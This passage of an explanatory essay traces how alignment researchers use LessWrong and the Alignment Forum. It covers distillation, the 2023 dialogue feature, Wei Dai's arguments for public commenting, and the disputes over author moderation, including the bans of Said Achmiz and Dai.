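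Distillation has worked well for teaching the basics. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both forums, wrote in its December 2025 fundraising appeal that it had built the Alignment Forum to make the field rely less on personal conversations with a few core researchers. It estimated that learning the subject from public material was basically impossible in 2017, or took over 200 hours, and that by 2020 many people could do it in 20 to 30 hours. Lightcone was estimating its own success, but the appeal also quotes Shah, who wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

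Distillation helps less with the waste that bothered Dai. Whoever writes up a discussion decides what to keep, so arguments they rejected are likely to be lost again, whereas a transcript keeps both sides.

### LessWrong's dialogues

In 2023 LessWrong introduced a format close to one Dai had proposed in 2019, in which people hold a live conversation and then post it as a single item. *Announcing Dialogues* describes a space where a few invited people talk and readers see the result. Participants can see each other's text as they type, and can draft a reply before the other person has finished. Before publication they can cut parts of the conversation, but changes to a partner's words appear as suggestions for the partner to accept or reject.

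Dialogues therefore offer the real-time replies that Shah valued most, and some privacy during the conversation. They don't offer the freedom he had to leave things unexplained, because other people will read the result. One user who had written several dialogues said each took substantially less time than almost any of their posts. Another spent a lot of time working out what their partner believed, and thought dialogues earned too little karma for the effort.

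A month or so after the launch, the team added a tool for finding conversation partners. *New LessWrong feature* explains that users could privately tick the names of people they wanted to talk to, and the site notified them only if the interest was mutual. The team hoped to connect people as a good host does at a retreat, and to produce something that others could read afterwards. Although the tool could make approaching someone less embarrassing, one user said they would never message their top matches, who all knew far more than they did, for fear of distracting them from alignment research.

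Dialogues do not seem to have caught on. In a survey of LessWrong users soon after the launch, only about 20% knew how to create one, though the button was directly below the one for writing a post. By March 2024, a user was telling others that they had to start one from another person's profile page. Someone else later wrote that they were sad to see dialogues used so little, and suggested that the site offer one whenever two people had a long exchange in the comments. One reader found most dialogues poor reading and thought the good ones resembled interviews, while another liked them much more than expected.

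Lightcone reported that almost twice as many people used LessWrong in 2025 as in previous years, so the lack of interest was not due to a lack of visitors. Lightcone's three largest coding projects for the site that year were a rewrite of the underlying software, better moderation tools and a personalized front page.

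## The case for public discussion and the dispute over criticism

Shared drafts and dialogues make public discussion easier, but researchers still need a reason to want it. Dai offered reasons for the field as a whole in 2017 and for individual researchers in July 2019.

### Forums compared with peer review

The 2017 argument came from a conversation about academic peer review, in which a journal asks a few experts to judge a paper before publishing it. Some people said the practice saved time because cranks and incompetents would otherwise overwhelm researchers. Dai replied that spotting cranks on a forum takes little effort, and described how he read LessWrong. If an article was in his own specialty, he could judge it easily and would comment if it was interesting. For other articles, he looked at the votes and comments to decide whether they deserved more attention.

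He saw two advantages in this. Every specialist can see all the unfiltered work in their field, so only one of them needs to notice something promising and alert the rest. And because comments are public, people who comment carelessly damage their own reputations.

A hypothetical example shows how much the first advantage could matter. Suppose an unusual but good paper has a 20% chance of impressing any given specialist. If a journal sends it to three referees, the chance that at least one likes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If 20 specialists read it on a forum, the chance that at least one speaks up for it is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. But if only four of the 20 use the forum, the chance falls to 59%. The 2017 argument therefore depends on the participation that Dai found missing in 2019. Bad work is also more likely to find a supporter among 20 readers than among three, so the forum needs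 specialists who are willing to object.

One reader answered that sorting out cranks takes so much effort that academics had given up on it, and that they had stopped doing it on LessWrong too. Someone suggested that a busy academic could read only posts that already had many upvotes or praise from a person they trusted. This saves time for later readers, but somebody still has to read the unsorted posts first.

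Two anonymous reviewers found important flaws in an article that another reader had published. The journal had required them to look for flaws and write a couple of pages each, but they might have ignored the article if the reader had only posted it. Dai's own list of disincentives supports this objection, since it includes getting too little engagement.

### Status as a reward for research

A well-regarded LessWrong user raised a different problem in the 2017 thread. The user suggested that the fun of solving problems together may not really be why people take part, and that they may only think of clever things to say if others reward them with status. This user found it very discouraging to post something and get no response, and asked how to set up a "status economy" that would encourage research. Journals offer publications and citations, and a forum can offer the attention of admired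 people, but the user thought LessWrong had lost most of those people by then.

Status can also pull people towards the wrong activity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, wrote a very popular Harry Potter fan fiction about rationality. According to the same user, it attracted few new researchers to AI risk, but many people who wanted to speculate about the story or write similar fiction.

The user exempted Dai from this because he had come up with updateless decision theory on his own. Dai replied that status was a significant motivation even for him, and that he probably wouldn't have developed the theory without forums, which gave him motivation and feedback.

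If that is right, researchers at a retreat may have less reason to post than Dai did, because colleagues and employers already give them the recognition that he got from forums. Rewarding forum posts with money or jobs might offset this, but a commenter in the thread warned that online discussion works partly because no money is at stake. If funders based grants on mailing-list debates, the debates might become political.

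### Commenting as a way of doing research

*Forum participation as a research strategy*, published less than three months after the list of disincentives, can be read as an answer to researchers who expect no benefit from posting. It sets aside what comments do for the field and lists six benefits for the person who writes them:

- Commenting takes little effort. To Dai it felt more like play than work, although full posts were harder.
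- It exposes gaps in one's knowledge. Someone who reads a post intending to comment notices what they don't understand, and the wish to avoid a stupid question pushes them to learn it.
- It keeps people up to date. Dai hadn't been following Stuart Armstrong's work on counterfactual oracles, a design for AI systems that only answer questions, until a contest made him want to take part.
- Arguments written in reply to one post often apply more widely, and Dai had expanded some of his into posts.
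- It produces new ideas. Updateless decision theory combined partial ideas that were already circulating, and other ideas came to him when he applied someone's latest proposal to a different subject.
- It prepares people to explain their own ideas, because they learn what other researchers believe and get practice at talking to them.

He recommended that researchers comment more, expect it to get easier with practice, and think of it as something they do for themselves. He said anyone who couldn't overcome the disincentives should tell the forum's administrators. He also wanted organisations to give money or status to people who made commenting their main research strategy, though the 2017 warning about money applies here.

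Dai thought the first benefit was the least likely to generalize. The other five may be real for everyone, but a researcher who spends 40 minutes polishing a comment puts much more time into getting them than Dai did.

The commenter who replied in the most detail broadly agreed with Dai, because alignment seemed to be shorter of ideas than of papers, but argued that some questions need data. Someone can find out whether a change to a machine learning model helps it learn faster by making the change and training the model, just as they can find out a city's population by conducting a census instead of debating it on a forum. Dai agreed that his advice wasn't universal, and added that people could comment a little more without making it their main strategy. His own best-known work on the forums was in decision theory, where collecting data usually can't settle the questions.

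The same commenter pointed out that people seldom distil long threads into something readable. Dai replied that nothing prevents them from doing so, and that academic papers rarely record how a disagreement was resolved either. The LessWrong team later tried several designs for distilling comment threads and found them all too clunky.

Another objection, which better explains why people at the retreat avoid posting, is that most of the six benefits also come from chatting with colleagues in an office. The commenter who raised it estimated that MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI had roughly 30 to 150 researchers, which seemed comparable to the number active on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Workshops and job changes spread ideas further. Many such researchers would therefore find the forums too noisy to be worth their time, while people working remotely would gain much more.

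The reply was that a forum lets someone follow far more lines of research than an office does, and that it is easy to skip a dull post but rude to walk away from a dull conversation. Both points seem right and show that an office researcher would gain something from commenting, but the gain may not be worth the effort.

### Said Achmiz and the cost of answering critics

Dai's arguments also assume that critics will speak up and authors will tolerate them. In 2018 LessWrong gave authors a way to avoid critics they couldn't tolerate. *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018) explains that authors could delete comments, delete whole threads without leaving a trace, and ban a user from one or all of their posts. Anyone whose comment was deleted this way would receive a private copy. Authors needed 50 karma to use these powers on their personal blog posts and 2,000 on front-page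 posts.

Several authors used the tools against Said Achmiz, a prolific commenter who often asked for definitions and examples and said so when the answers didn't satisfy him. In August 2025 Habryka banned Achmiz from the whole site for three years. Habryka estimated in the announcement, *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), that he had spent around 100 hours a year in almost every one of the previous seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented.

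Habryka's main complaint was about the effort of answering critical comments. He guessed that a good answer usually takes about five times as long to write as the comment itself. The critic can leave at any moment, but the author feels responsible for replying. A few questions that each took 10 minutes to write could therefore take up an author's afternoon, whether or not the post was good. Habryka thought authors couldn't simply ignore Achmiz, because his comments implied that an author who didn't answer deserved to be judged for it. Rohin Shah had described much the same burden in 2019.

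Habryka also wrote that many top authors had named Achmiz as a leading reason for not posting. If true, this would be strong evidence for the first item on Dai's list, criticism that feels too harsh. Zack M. Davis, a longtime LessWrong author and a friend of Achmiz, investigated the claim in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026). Two months before the ban, Habryka had named several such authors, including the essayists Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Habryka said he and Alexander had discussed Achmiz around 2019; Alexander didn't remember this but basically trusted Habryka's account. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz became positive once he learned that Achmiz was being disagreeable on purpose.

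Davis did find authors who objected to Achmiz. Duncan Sabien had withheld a post because of him, and Elizabeth van Nostrand thought it would be good if he left. Two others disliked his comments, but one opposed banning him from the site and the other thought letting authors ban him from their own posts was a good solution. Davis counted only Sabien as a clear case of an author Achmiz had deterred. Someone else in the wider argument reported complaints from unnamed respected contributors, saying that one had left because of Achmiz and three or four had become less active because of a pattern he exemplified.

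Harsh or persistent criticism seems to have driven some authors away, though probably fewer than Habryka's wording suggests. This is weak evidence about alignment researchers, since Sabien and van Nostrand write mainly about other subjects. Habryka said he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained.

Davis also argued that the difference in effort did not matter, because an honest author should welcome probing questions as help with checking their work, and readers can downvote bad questions. But an author who welcomes questions still has to find time to answer them. Davis's other argument is stronger. Habryka had acknowledged that LessWrong was valuable because it forced people to get their arguments together, and Davis thought no forum could do that without commenters who point out mistakes. Authors who disliked Achmiz could already keep him off their posts, and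 eight had done so, so it is not obvious why everyone else had to lose him too. Habryka answered that Achmiz had criticized authors for using their moderation powers, which made others reluctant to use them.

### Dai's ban and the case against author moderation

None of Dai's 2019 proposals would have let authors remove criticism. He later said that he hadn't objected much when LessWrong introduced author moderation, partly because he understood the wish to attract Yudkowsky back. By mid-2025 he was arguing against author moderation. He said that authors, including himself, are biased about their critics. He sometimes thought a comment on his own post was bad until he saw other people upvote it and tried harder to understand it.

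In November 2025 the author Tsvi banned Dai from his posts without warning. Dai wrote that it seemed unfair for one side of an argument to act as the judge. He was also confused, because he had never felt any need to ban people from his own posts and couldn't see what he had done to deserve it. And he felt alienated from a community that he had thought was unusually close to his own way of thinking. He suspected that the administrators underestimated these harms because authors would almost never ban an administrator. Habryka replied that he had received moderation warnings on another forum, and that one of the roughly 30 users whom LessWrong authors had ever banned was a moderator.

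Tsvi lifted the ban a day later and wrote a post explaining it. He had assumed that a ban was like blocking someone on Twitter. By then Dai had little or no motivation to talk to him. A moderator guessed that Dai was one of about 20 people who could contribute to some of the subjects Tsvi wanted to discuss, so even a short ban was a serious loss.

Others reacted differently. One user found a warning from Tsvi stressful, but adjusted and stayed. Another had been banned from several people's journals on an earlier site and said it hadn't bothered them. Commenters evidently vary in how much a ban hurts them, as authors do with criticism. A rule that protects sensitive authors can therefore drive out critics who are sensitive to bans. Dai's 2019 list doesn't include this problem. It does include feeling ignored when someone stops replying, but a ban also prevents the critic from continuing.

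### Habryka's case for author moderation

Habryka thought somebody had to moderate, and that the alternative to author bans was more site-wide bans. Some people contribute well in general but can't get along with each other, and moderators can't keep track of every such pair. If authors set their own rules, the site can also contain several cultures. He had once cited the Alignment Forum as a good example of this, but by July 2025 he considered its structure "a pretty big mistake" for mostly unrelated reasons.

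He also denied that a ban silences anyone. The critic can write a separate post, and LessWrong automatically links to it below the original. This protects important criticism better than ordinary criticism. Dai had written in 2019 that posts took him more effort than comments, and few people will write a whole post to correct one paragraph.

Much of the disagreement depends on how well voting works. Dai argued that readers can downvote comments they dislike, so authors don't need to delete them. Moderation by authors therefore makes the most difference when they remove comments that readers like, which is also when their bias is most worrying. Habryka replied that people almost never downvote comments, and that most posts get too few comments for sorting by karma to matter. The comment by Achmiz that set off the mid-2025 argument supports Dai's position, because it was the top comment on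 its post and among the most popular on the site when the post's author banned him.

Yudkowsky's experience suggests the tools haven't solved the problem for authors either. When Dai asked him to reconsider his old request for them, he said they had not drawn him back. "Even dealing with Twitter feels better than dealing with LW comments," he wrote, because LessWrong commenters put more effort into misinterpreting him and got more upvotes for it. He left such comments up because he didn't expect the audience to sympathize if he deleted them, and because deleting them would waste the commenters' work. The last time he had something to post, he would have posted it only if he could turn comments off entirely.

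Another participant expected that many of the comments Yudkowsky had in mind would be reasonable questions, and thought he sometimes misread his critics as badly as they misread him. This is hard to settle from outside. Yudkowsky's complaint does resemble those of Shah and Hadfield-Menell, who also felt that LessWrong commenters were answering something they hadn't said, but deleting comments doesn't help readers understand an author better.

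Dai's strongest reason for wanting criticism that authors can't delete came from his own experience. The first online communities he joined, Usenet newsgroups and the cypherpunks mailing list, had no moderation. People attacked his ideas, and he could only argue back or ignore them. He thought this must have shaped how he reasoned, and feared that if the last such place disappeared, "there will never be another Wei Dai." He also admitted that much of the abuse was probably harmful and that he wouldn't want to bring it back. Habryka wanted an explanation of how undeletable criticism produces good thinkers, and one commenter said the connection could be a coincidence. Dai is a single case, and nobody knows how many promising people those lists drove away.

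### Proposed compromises and the outcome

Dai suggested that authors could propose a ban, which would take effect only if a site moderator agreed that the person had broken a real rule. Authors could also mute anyone they couldn't stand, which would hide that person's comments from the author but not from anyone else. A visible mark on muted comments would show readers why the author hadn't replied, which might have relieved some of the pressure Shah described. Authors could also prominently label comments as misunderstanding their post.

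Habryka preferred a way to appeal bans. He thought muting would be far worse than the existing system, because people in the same thread would no longer be reading the same conversation. He said this leads to a hundred copies of the same reply on Twitter. Another user proposed trying muting for two months, which would have tested his prediction.

Neither side persuaded the other. Authors could still ban commenters when Davis wrote his reply in 2026, and Achmiz's ban runs until August 2028. Dai said he had given up trying to convince the LessWrong team. He was not leaving the site completely, but he expected to spend much of his remaining attention there on how it handles criticism.
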